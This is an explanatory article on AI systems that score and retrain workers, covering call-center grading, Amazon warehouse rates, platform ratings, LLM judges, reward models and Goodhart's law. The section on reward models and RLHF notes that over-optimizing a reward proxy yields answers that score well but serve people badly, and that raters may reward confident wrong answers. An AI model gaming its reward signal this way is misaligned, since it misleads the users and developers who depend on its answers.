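# AI systems that evaluate and retrain people, and the drift of human norms

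## What does it mean for an AI to evaluate and retrain people?

An AI evaluator is an automated system that scores, ranks or corrects a person's work. Such systems now grade customer-service calls, peer reviews and job applications, and check umpires' decisions. People who work under one tend to learn what it rewards and adjust, so the system retrains them whether or not anyone intended it to. When many people adjust in the same direction, their norm, or shared standard of good or proper work, may gradually change, which is called norm drift. Its effects can reach beyond the workplace because developers build AI systems from records of human work and judgment, so a standard that people picked up from one system can become part of the next.

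### One agent and six links

A hypothetical call-center agent handles billing complaints for a telephone company. Software records and transcribes each call. A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots, then receives the transcript and a rubric, which is a list of questions the employer wants answered about every call. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives "Did the agent greet the customer?" as a typical question. The study comes from Observe.AI, which sells such software. The models it describes answer yes or no to each question and write coaching notes, and the scores directly influence pay and promotion.

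The *score* is the first step in the loop, and it contains errors. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested 22 models on 1,036 quality questions about real calls at the vendor Dialpad. The best model matched the reference answer 88 percent of the time. At that rate, a ten-question scorecard would contain more than one wrong answer on average.

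The next step is the *response*. The agent reads in the coaching notes that she lost points on several calls for not acknowledging the customer's concern, and starts saying "I understand how frustrating this must be" in the first minute of every call. A manager who sees only the score cannot tell whether this calms customers down or is gaming, which means raising the score without improving the work.

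Some months later, the agent says the sentence without thinking, even on calls that nobody grades. This is *lasting change*, the third link. By then, forty colleagues under the same rubric have settled on much the same sentence, which is *convergence*. The result is homogenization, a fall in the variety of what different people produce or decide.

The company keeps recordings of the agent's calls, so the agent's new manner becomes training data for the next model. Vendors train most contact-center AI tools on call recordings, chat transcripts and customer notes, according to *Meta Is Building AI Agents From Keystrokes*, an article in the trade publication CX Today. Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) describe a direct way of doing this in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*. They sampled about 1,000 sales calls, separated those by top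 agents from those by average ones, and studied about 40 of the best in depth to draft a job description. They then added product knowledge, ways of handling objections and sample dialogues to produce a written playbook for an AI voice agent to follow when selling. They add that the same text can serve as a training manual for human agents, who would then learn the same standard. If a company picks its top agents by automated score, the playbook will include whatever behavior the scoring rewarded.

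Each link in this chain needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail. An agent may ignore the coaching notes, or stop saying the sentence once the employer drops the question. Colleagues may find different ways to satisfy the same rubric, and some companies will never give their recordings to a developer. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on how people and AI systems interact, describes how users adjust to the systems while developers retrain them on new data. Whether the resulting habits spread through communities and become accepted ways of working is still an empirical question, according to the review.

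### Behavior, skill and norms

"The agent has changed" can refer to at least three things, namely behavior, skill and norms. Behavior is what the agent does on a given day, which recordings capture. Skill is what the agent can do, including on problems the rubric doesn't cover and with the software switched off. Measuring skill requires setting a task and judging the result by a standard other than the score in question. A norm is shared by a group. For example, saying the sympathetic sentence is a norm when agents consider a call poor without it, expect one another to say it, and correct newcomers who leave it out. Identifying a norm requires asking people what they approve of and expect, and watching whom they praise or blame.

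People's behavior, skills and norms can change separately. A call-center agent whose pay depends on saying a particular sentence may say it two hundred times a week, yet think it silly and be no better at settling a disputed bill. Agents may also come to believe that a proper call is a patient one while a time limit keeps all their calls short. Their norm would then have changed, but the change wouldn't be detectable in recordings of their calls.

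Uber and Lyft drivers are a real example. In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 of them about working under passenger ratings. One driver, who wanted only five-star ratings, offered passengers a choice of music, control of the air conditioning and a tray of candy. Yet many drivers thought the ratings reflected traffic, prices and drunk passengers as much as their own service, and they stopped caring about their rating once it was safely above the level at which the company might remove them. One said they used to worry about a 4.85 but no longer did. The ratings affected what drivers did, but the interviews don't show whether any driver came to see offering candy as part of good driving. A driver who stops watching the score might or might not keep offering it.

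A change in behavior may persist after the machine is gone and still not be a norm. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and others in which pairs of people steered robotic vehicles by remote control. Automatic steering assistance made participants less inclined to take turns giving way, and the effect persisted after the experimenters switched the assistance off. The machine helped participants steer but did not score them. Yasseri and colleagues call this effect carryover, meaning behavior that persists beyond the encounter that produced it. A stable norm also requires shared expectations and reinforcement across many encounters, and they call for studies that follow people over time to see whether carryover leads to stable norms. Internalization lies between the two. A person who internalizes a standard holds it as their own and follows it when nobody is scoring, even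 if the rest of the office ignores it.

Drift can be beneficial. Suppose customer service agents used to discuss accounts without verifying who was calling. Verification is then added to the AI's scoring rubric, and after a year the staff themselves consider skipping it sloppy. The norm has drifted toward the machine's standard, and customers are safer for it. AI feedback can also raise measured performance. *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment at a US software company in which support agents who chose to consult frequent AI feedback improved on a performance measure, although adding a comparison with colleagues reduced the gain. This result concerns the behavior, and possibly the skill, of people who chose to see the feedback. Judging whether a drift is good requires knowing what the old standard was and how closely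 the new one follows what the organization or its customers need.

### Proxies, LLM judges and reward models

A telephone company wants to solve its customers' problems. Because it cannot reliably tell from a transcript whether a problem was solved, it scores whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. This score measures a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the company wants. Proxies are unavoidable, and a good one rises and falls with the real goal. A proxy becomes a problem when someone can change it without affecting that goal.

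Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested how easily this happens. They took 3,000 real transcripts and produced versions with changes that should not affect the grade. In one set, an agent's "I see" became "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that", while the handling of the customer's problem stayed the same. Other sets changed the agent's name, level of formality or record of past scores. A separate model checked that edits to the dialogue had preserved its meaning. The researchers then counted how often an answer changed from yes to no or from no to yes. Across 18 models, the average rate ranged from 5.4 to 13.0 percent, and it reached 16.4 percent in the worst case, when the grading model also saw information about the agent's history. The grade therefore depends partly on things unrelated to the quality of the service, and an agent who discovers which ones can easily get a better score. Because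 the count includes changes in both directions, it does not show that lavish sympathy raises scores.

A grader of this sort is an LLM judge, a large language model that receives a rubric and some text to grade. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) prints the full instructions for one that grades AI systems' answers to business questions. The model must be impartial and rely only on the text supplied. It gives each answer a 0 or 1 for whether it is a substantive response, another 0 or 1 for whether it addresses the question, and marks from 1 to 7 for completeness and for freedom from irrelevant detail. An off-topic answer cannot earn marks for completeness. These few lines alone define the standard, so whoever edits them changes it for everything the judge grades afterward.

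An LLM judge's choice can depend on the order in which it sees the responses. Laskar and colleagues showed several models pairs of AI-written summaries and lists of action items, then showed them the same pairs in reverse order. For 46 percent of the pairs, one model chose whichever response came first both times. In other tests, the models judged whether a human agent had carried out a required step, or rated an AI agent on communication quality and adherence to instructions.

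AI developers have the telephone company's problem too. They want a model that gives good answers, but it is hard to specify what makes an answer good. One solution is to ask people to compare answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this method, includes a pair of answers that can serve as an example. A user writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practice a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests doing one quick run-through, focusing on the one or two most important points, and resting. A rater, a person paid to label data or compare outputs, reads both and marks the second as better. The dataset stores the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

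From many thousands of such choices developers train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer. It gives every answer a number, and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(second preferred to first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two replies. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks the second is one half. If the warm reply scores 2 and the blunt one 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks the warm one is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the model so that answers the raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, only for which reply the rater picked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments people make under particular instructions, in a cultural context and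 often in a hurry, and that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train a language model. In Lambert's account, developers first train the language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and train the reward model. In the last stage, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing too hard for it produces answers that score well but serve people badly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on problems with checkable answers.

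Training a language model with a reward model resembles scoring call center agents, since both use a proxy for quality and create pressure to raise the proxy score. But an algorithm changes the language model's parameters directly, while a call center agent can argue with the score, ignore it or resign. The two processes are also connected through the people who rate the model's replies. If years of working under automated scores have shifted their idea of a good reply, the reward model will learn the shifted idea.

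### From sampled calls to every call

Employers graded calls long before they had language models. A supervisor or trained evaluator listened to a few and filled in a standard form. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report that human reviewers usually heard less than 5 percent of calls, and that they were inconsistent and had their own biases. In the remaining calls, agents applied whatever standard they or their team had.

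Call centers grew quickly at the end of the 1990s, and software took over part of the monitoring. Taylor and Bain (1999) gave the work a lasting description in the title of their paper, *An assembly line in the head*. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, recall the conditions it described, in which programs routed the calls and dictated the pace while supervisors and recording software closely monitored the operators. Fernie and Metcalf went further and described the call center as an "electronic panopticon", after the prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking. They argued that supervisory power there had been "rendered perfect". Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?*, rejected this, citing evidence from a telecommunications call center where employees were finding ways to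 resist. Their objection still applies to any account of the loop that treats the worker's response as automatic.

The term "algorithmic management" dates from the mid-2010s. Lee and colleagues used it in 2015 for software that does managers' jobs, together with the institutional arrangements that support it. At Uber and Lyft, the software assigned rides, showed where fares were rising, and tracked each driver's average star rating and rate of accepted requests, which let a few managers per city oversee very large numbers of drivers. The term's use has since widened. Eurofound's *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a 2026 literature review from the EU agency for living and working conditions, includes simple rule-based programs as well as AI that learns. Algorithmic management now commonly means the use of software, with or without AI, to assign,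 monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers.

In 2015, ride-hailing software could average passengers' star ratings but could not assess the ride itself. Language models can assess any work that leaves text or speech behind. Pannini and Benassi write that supervisors used to listen to a sample of an agent's calls, whereas an AI can now analyze all of them. At Co-op Legal Services in Britain, an OpenAI model assesses more than 50 aspects of each call with clients seeking advice on probate, according to a Guardian investigation summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Co-op Legal Services Uses an OpenAI Model to Score Probate Calls* (2026). The Co-op describes the system as a support tool that makes no decisions. One of its workers called the experience "different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes".

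When an AI system scores every call, agents no longer have many unheard calls in which to keep speaking the way they used to. The same rubric also applies to everyone, without the variation that came from having different supervisors. The company gets a graded transcript of every conversation instead of a supervisor's notes on a few, and a developer who wants examples of good calls can sort the transcripts by score.

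## Where are workers scored by AI, and how do they respond?

Estimates of how common automated scoring is vary widely, mostly because surveys cover different groups and measure different things. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, compared several surveys of algorithmic management in the EU. In a 2024 survey of working conditions, 42.3 percent of workers were subject to it, ranging from 27 percent in Greece to 70 percent in Denmark. A Eurobarometer poll put the figure at 51.3 percent. But a 2024 survey of enterprises estimated that 14.5 percent of firms used it. All three figures could be roughly right, since large companies employ more people and are more likely to use the software. They probably overstate how common scoring is, because algorithmic management also includes programs that only draw up shifts.

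### Three surveys and whom they asked

For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of algorithmic management tool. Four kinds instruct workers, for example by allocating shifts or clients. Seven monitor them, tracking things like work speed, location or the tone of conversations. The other four evaluate them by setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or maintaining a leaderboard.

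The table gives the percentage of managers who said their firms had such tools. The last row comes from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD.

| Tools in use | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 | 90 | 79 | 40 |
| Instruction | about 90 | 69 | 25 |
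| Monitoring | about 90 | 67 | 32 |
| Evaluation | about 90 | 35 | 11 |
| Monitoring of conversations and messages | 55 | 6 | 8 |

Overall adoption was similar in the four European countries, at 76 percent in Italy, 78 percent in Germany and Spain, and 81 percent in France. Evaluation tools were much less common there, at 27 percent in Italy and 40 percent in France. In the United States, more than three-quarters of managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools. Across all the countries, more firms used software to reward good performance (23 percent) than to sanction poor performance (14 percent).

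These are managers' statements about their firms, so we can't tell from them how many workers receive a score or how much depends on it. The OECD's definition is also very broad. It covers software that only collects data about workers, and many of the tools contain no AI. A firm counts as an adopter whether it uses one scheduling program or all 15 tools, and the OECD attributes its high totals to this breadth. In 2024 and 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed a representative sample of working-age people in all 27 EU countries. It found that digital monitoring of working hours was common and that algorithmic management, including automated performance evaluation, was less common.

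Scoring is far more common among people who find work through online platforms. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes a survey of people who work entirely online, such as software developers, teachers and translators. About 78 percent said the platform tracked their time, 67 percent said it monitored their communications, and 53 percent said it recorded their screens or keystrokes. Between 71 and 76 percent received points or ratings, and 64 to 70 percent appeared on leaderboards. About a third faced no penalty for poor performance, more than 40 percent received warnings first, and 20 to 27 percent worked through platforms that would suspend or remove them immediately if they fell below a threshold.

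Close control extended beyond simple, repetitive tasks. More than half of the software developers worked under what Eurofound calls comprehensive control, which combines heavy surveillance, rankings, penalties and little choice of task. Across the whole sample, the share was 43 percent.

Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* draws on a survey of 3,830 people from 15 countries. They were a convenience sample, recruited because researchers could reach them rather than at random, so the percentages may not hold for platform workers in general. The survey left out drivers and couriers, and platform work of every kind makes up only 2 to 5 percent of EU employment. Many of the ratings start with a client's opinion, which the software combines with measures such as response time and completion rate.

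The most direct evidence from call centers is a survey of more than 700 workers that Pannini and Benassi ran in Britain in November 2025. Among agents in telecoms and finance, 81.3 percent faced constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, the automated rating of the feeling expressed in a conversation. The share of agents with a sentiment score may be lower, since a call can be recorded without being scored. Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives at eight call centers, who said that sentiment-related metrics could affect the variable part of an agent's pay, such as bonuses, by up to 40 percent. That was the largest effect the representatives had seen or heard of, and they tend to hear from members who have a problem. Even so, an agent who could lose a large part of a bonus has a strong reason to find out what the software rewards.

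### Scoring a call about probate

Co-op Legal Services is one of the few employers whose AI scoring system is known in some detail to outsiders. As noted in the previous section, it uses an OpenAI model to check more than 50 aspects of each call. Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, reports that the software turns these checks into a percentage score. Managers use the pass and fail results to analyze employees' performance. According to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's investigation, the company had introduced the monitoring only a couple of months earlier. It covers dozens of staff, some of whom spend several hours a day on monitored calls.

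A percentage of this kind can hide an important failure. If all the criteria counted equally, each would be worth less than two points, so a call handler could fail to answer the customer's main question and still score 98. The purposes of the score may also conflict. The Co-op says it wants to keep empathy at the heart of its service, but the Guardian reported that the company also uses the data to find ways of improving sales. Some callers have just lost a relative, and the kindest thing may be to leave the sale for another day. Whether the call handler loses points for that depends on the company's criteria.

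The scores will sometimes be wrong, so call handlers will need a way to contest them. At the error rate of the best model in the Dialpad study described earlier, a 50-question form would contain about six wrong answers, though the Co-op's system may do better or worse. In the reply Rose quotes, the company promises support, coaching and human judgment but does not describe a procedure for challenging a score. It also says that nobody has made a formal complaint or raised a grievance about the system, and that a recent staff survey contained no negative reference to it. This is weak evidence that staff are content, because the system was only months old and employees who disliked it had spoken to a newspaper anonymously.

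AI monitoring of workers' speech is spreading to jobs that never had recorded calls. In February 2026, Burger King announced an AI assistant in employees' headsets that can detect phrases such as "please" and "thank you", and was piloting it in 500 US restaurants, according to Tech Times UK. The company said it wanted to understand service patterns and coach staff, and would not score individuals on particular phrases.

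### Complying and experimenting

Surveys can establish how many people work under a score, but it is easier to learn how they respond from long studies of a few workplaces. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) examines Amazon's fulfillment centers, the warehouses where staff store, pick and pack orders. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities run by the workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 centers in 12 US states. None was a manager. The researchers had no direct access to the warehouse floor, so they relied on the accounts of people who used these forums and were willing to talk. Many others declined, usually because they had signed a non-disclosure agreement or were too tired.

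Workers call their score the rate, meaning the number of tasks they complete in an hour. It is calculated from the barcodes they scan and doesn't require a language model. On the forums, workers say a newly hired picker is expected to pick more than 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. Workers who fall short may be disciplined or fired.

The simplest response is to comply. The rate calculation includes break times, so workers who spend 15 minutes in the break room have to speed up to compensate. One worker called this rule "a little strange" but said people worked harder to satisfy it. The same worker said managers treated even 99.6 percent of the target as underperformance if they didn't accept an employee's excuse.

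Two interviewees who had worked with the warehouse's figures as well as its goods said they had begun to see colleagues as numbers. One of them, who had helped run the picking process, tried to fight the habit but on busy days would send someone to pick for ten hours and forget to say hello. Two recollections can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a score may influence how fast people work and also how they judge one another, which matters for norms.

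Workers cannot simply comply when they don't know what raises their scores. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on a platform that had introduced a rating algorithm with hidden criteria. The research took more than three years and combined interviews, archival data and Rahman's observations as a registered user. Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others cut back their activity on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they already were, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had fallen. Rahman's "invisible cage" is a form of control in which people can't predict the criteria for success or changes to them.

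In an earlier dissertation, *Invisible cages*, Rahman (2019) calls the result "superstitious reactivity", because people could never verify whether their actions had contributed to their success. For example, a freelancer might start ending every project with a long thank-you message. If her score happens to go up that month, she might keep writing them and recommend the practice to others, even though the platform may never have rewarded such messages. An opaque score can therefore produce habits that nobody designed and that even someone who knew the scoring formula could not predict.

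Workers in ordinary workplaces also guess at how they are monitored. Some Amazon workers learned how the company tracked them only by chance or from a colleague, and they used online forums to work out the rest. In Britain, Pannini and Benassi heard of agents whose scores had dropped without explanation after sentiment analysis was introduced. Managers and software suppliers typically said that the software analyzed only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives suspected that tone or accent also counted. An agent who believes the representatives may start disguising an accent, whether or not it affects the score.

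### Gaming the rate

In its literature review, Eurofound expects gaming mainly on platforms, where workers can fake their GPS location or turn down orders strategically. It argues that more direct supervision in conventional workplaces leaves little room for covert tactics. The Amazon interviews are evidence against this argument, because workers there have supervisors close by and still described many tactics they call "tricks".

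Pickers have one trick for avoiding routes with items scattered across the warehouse. A picker who receives such a route logs out of the scanner and waits five minutes. The software then gives the route to someone else, and the picker logs back in, probably to a better one. This is gaming in the strict sense, because the picker's rate improves but the total amount of walking doesn't fall, since a colleague now has to do it.

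Other tricks are harder to classify. A worker shelving ten copies of a book is supposed to scan each copy, put it on the shelf, and scan the shelf before starting on the next. One interviewee instead scanned a single copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelved the whole pile at once. This reduces both the average time per item and the number of movements. The books still end up in the right place if the worker has counted correctly, but a miscount makes the inventory wrong. Another worker printed the barcodes for items and their locations and scanned the printouts, which saved walking to each location in the order the software prescribed. She described such tricks as finding her own way to do the work. Some of them may be real improvements in method, but they raise the rate just as the trick with the routes does.

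According to one interviewee, some managers protected their own figures by editing workers' activity records to hide hours that would have lowered the warehouse's measured output per hour. A company that relied on those records would be learning from numbers altered at two levels.

In May 2026, Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI tools every week. It ranked them on internal leaderboards by how many tokens they consumed. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reports that employees ran unnecessary AI tasks to raise their counts, and that Amazon scrapped the scheme within the month.

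This case shows how much the choice of proxy matters, although no AI was judging the developers' work. A warehouse worker who shelves ten books by an unapproved method still gets the books shelved, whereas a developer can use any number of tokens, each of which costs the company money, without producing anything. The trade-press account doesn't give the number of developers who did this, so it can't show that most of them did.

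### Whose interests the tricks serve

Most of the warehouse tricks keep the rate high, which is also what Amazon wants. Cheon and Erickson explain this with an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where machine operators made a game of beating their quotas. Burawoy found the game absorbing and noticed that playing it meant cooperating with management to produce more. Workers can't dispute the rules of the game while they are playing to win. On this account, Amazon workers who invent tricks gain some control and satisfaction while accepting the rate as the target to beat.

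The argument is persuasive for tricks that raise the rate, but it explains less about people who sit on cases of water because their workstation has no chair. It is also the researchers' interpretation. The workers complained that the rates were unfair and that managers treated them as numbers, so beating the target did not mean they approved of it. Their behavior had changed without clear signs of internalization, as the previous section used the term.

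Tricks may also help the company by exposing weak points in its software. Cheon and Erickson considered whether Amazon might read their findings and close the loopholes, forcing workers to invent new tricks. They thought this unlikely because most of the tricks suited management anyway. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), an article in Human Relations, uses interviews with 37 managers of digital labor platforms to examine whether workers inadvertently strengthen the systems they are trying to resist. Managers are well placed to describe the tactics they noticed and what they changed in response. But they cannot describe tactics they never detected, so their accounts will tend to make resistance look more futile than it is.

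If companies do learn from resistance in this way, the scoring and workers' tactics will keep changing in response to each other. A study that examines a workplace only once would miss later changes, and the workers it describes may have changed their tactics by the time it is published.

### Withdrawing and organizing

Some workers respond by putting less time or effort into the work being scored. Some freelancers in Rahman's study, for example, reduced their activity. At Amazon, workers usually withdrew for a few minutes. Pickers discovered that time spent on a certain menu screen did not count as time since the last scan, so they opened it before going to the bathroom. Friends at neighboring stations would also scan an item for an absent colleague before the software registered a gap.

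Others may leave or avoid closely monitored work. In Eurofound's survey, 52 percent of platform workers aged 50 to 65 said their communications were monitored, compared with 72 percent of younger workers. Eurofound suggests that older workers use their experience and reputation to get onto less controlling platforms, but it didn't test this explanation. Such choices can make evidence about adaptation hard to interpret, because if the people who most dislike a score leave, the remaining staff will appear to have adapted to it even if no individual has changed.

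Collective resistance is rarer in these studies. Cheon and Erickson found little of it at Amazon, although workers shared tips online. They suggest that measuring each person separately encourages individual solutions, and that the company's efforts to prevent unions may also play a part. The pace of work and the layout of the stations leave little opportunity to talk. But Cheon and Erickson also cite research on a food distribution center where a small group of workers coordinated slowdowns. Tech Times UK reports that more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against software that tracked their keystrokes and screens to gather training data for AI, and that the company paused the program in June 2026. That software did not score anyone, however, and Meta's employees probably had more bargaining power than warehouse staff do.

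Formal consultation could give workers influence before their employer adopts a system. In the OECD survey, 63 percent of firms claimed to consult workers, but TUAC notes that they mainly consulted managers. In the British call centers, employers often consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the AI, so staff had little say over how scores would affect pay or discipline.

### When a manager can correct the score

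In the OECD survey, 60 percent of managers who used automated scoring tools said the tools had improved their decisions. American managers commonly believed the software reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Workers could also benefit if a consistent standard replaced a supervisor's whims, but there is less evidence that they do. In the editorial *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026), based on a review of 39 studies, Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues call the evidence for positive outcomes limited and largely theoretical. The studies more often linked algorithmic management to time pressure, stress and a loss of autonomy. In one survey of 5,141 workers in Nordic countries, those under intensive algorithmic management had nearly double the stress levels of workers without it. This comparison cannot establish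 cause, since employers may install such software where work is already stressful.

What happens after a bad score seems to affect how workers respond. Some of the British call centers let agents ask a manager to review calls that the software has marked down, while in others such a review is hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could easily challenge the score and a manager could correct it. That doesn't mean they liked it, and the finding comes from interviews at a small number of workplaces. Employers that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways. But it makes sense that people will tolerate an imperfect measure more readily if its mistakes don't automatically reduce their pay.

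The Amazon interviews show that managers can be inconsistent under this arrangement. When the software records several minutes of inactivity, the worker has to explain the gap, and the manager decides whether to clear it. One worker said that managers sometimes accepted the explanation and sometimes issued a warning anyway. Another, whom the system had wrongly recorded as being on break for an hour, avoided trouble because of a decent relationship with management and knew that others might not. Correction by a manager therefore helps most when it follows a rule that applies to everyone, such as the right to human review that EU law gives platform workers. Without such a rule, workers have to meet the software's standards and also stay on good terms with the manager who can overrule it.

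Managers must also understand the score well enough to correct it. Many managers in the British call centers appeared to have a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked. In the OECD survey, 27 percent of managers who used algorithmic tools said they had trouble following the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong.

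## Why would a score change what people do?

The workers in the previous section complied with their scores, gamed them or put in less effort. Economists and computer scientists have built models that predict when people will respond in these ways and whether the work gets better or worse. The models formalize a worry that people usually express as two informal laws.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original statement in full. Goodhart's law is better known as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording that FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* attributes to Strathern in 1997. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell,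 goes further. The more a number counts in social decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. An employment office that rates its staff by job placements may find that they concentrate on applicants who would have found work anyway. The figures then become less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts, and the people who are hardest to place get less help.

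Neither law explains why some targets, such as the identity checks in the first section, do no harm.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. The first requires no change in behavior. If each employee's score is their true quality plus some random error, a company that promotes its ten highest scorers will promote some who were lucky, so their quality will on average be lower than their scores. Second, a measure may track the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Third, the person in charge may change the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Finally, people with goals of their own may adapt to the measure, and Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category. A gap between scores and quality therefore does not prove that workers are gaming the measure. The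 models in the rest of this section mostly concern people who adapt.

### Paying for part of the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example was the dispute over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favor of the basic skills on the test. Standard economic models could not represent this disagreement because they included only one kind of effort, which a bonus could only increase.

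In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. Effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, since the worker's time and attention are limited. The employer cannot observe effort, only an imperfect measure of some results. The employer pays a fixed amount plus a bonus proportional to that measure. The worker dislikes risk, and will do some work without a bonus because work is pleasant up to a point.

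Suppose the call-center agent from the first section has eight units of effort for a call and divides them between following the script (s) and solving the customer's problem (p). The true value of the call is √(s·p), so a call that lacks either is worth nothing. The company's score counts only s.

| Script (s) | Problem (p) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
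| 7 | 1 | 7 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

An even split gives the highest possible value, 4. If the agent moves to a 7–1 split, her score rises from 4 to 7 while the value of the call falls by about a third. However, an agent who used to ignore most of the script and moves from 1–7 to 4–4 raises both her score and the value of the call. A company that piloted the score with such agents would see scores and quality rise together and might conclude that the score was a sound proxy for quality. Quality would start to fall only after the agents had passed the even split.

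If the agent cared only about her bonus, she would not stop at 7 but would put all eight units into the script. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when an unmeasured part of a job is essential, the best contract of this form is a flat fee. Their example is a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all of the contractor's effort to speed. Under a flat fee, the contractor has no financial reason to favor either part of the job, so he is willing to divide his effort as the homeowner prefers. The unmeasured part of the call-center agent's job is also essential, so in this model the company would do better to pay a fixed wage than to pay for script-following.

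When workers do some of both tasks even with a bonus, the best rate of pay depends on how the tasks interact. If the company can measure the scored task without error and the other task not at all, the formula is:

best bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the scored task, and B₂ is the same for the unscored task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unscored task gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. But one task can also make the other easier. If a polite opening calms the customer, who then explains the problem more clearly, C₁₂ is negative and the company should pay more for the opening than it is worth by itself.

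Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this helps explain why so many jobs pay no bonus. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. The owners also gained or lost from the restaurant's long-term value, so they had a reason not to neglect it. This pattern fits the model, but other differences between owners and employees could also produce it.

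AI evaluators change what an employer can afford to measure. According to this theory, that is an improvement if the software measures something the old score left out, such as whether the agent fixed the bill. A longer rubric is no protection by itself, because fifty questions about how an agent speaks would only strengthen the incentive to concentrate on speaking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest redesigning jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A telephone company could pay one group for accurate identity checks and give the staff who settle disputed bills a fixed salary.

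Two recent papers extend this reasoning to work done with AI. In *Performance Manipulation* (2026), people compete in machine-learning contests and divide their effort between creative work, which the organizer wants, and mechanical work that only improves the measured result. AI has made the mechanical work easy, and contestants do too much of it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who label data with an AI assistant and choose how carefully to check its answers. If their pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the assistant improves. Suppose a labeler values the effort of checking an answer at one cent, and checking always catches a mistake. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, a bonus of ten cents per correct answer makes checking worthwhile. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus has to be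 a dollar.

### Crossing a cutoff

Many scores matter mainly at a cutoff, which determines whether an applicant gets an interview or a driver keeps access to a platform. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Contestant knows the rule and can change the features it uses, but doing so reduces Contestant's payoff. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A rejected contestant therefore moves to the nearest accepted position if getting there reduces the payoff by less than 2, and otherwise stays put.

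Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a family's home correlates with a child's success at school, so an admissions algorithm might use it. Parents who found out could then buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

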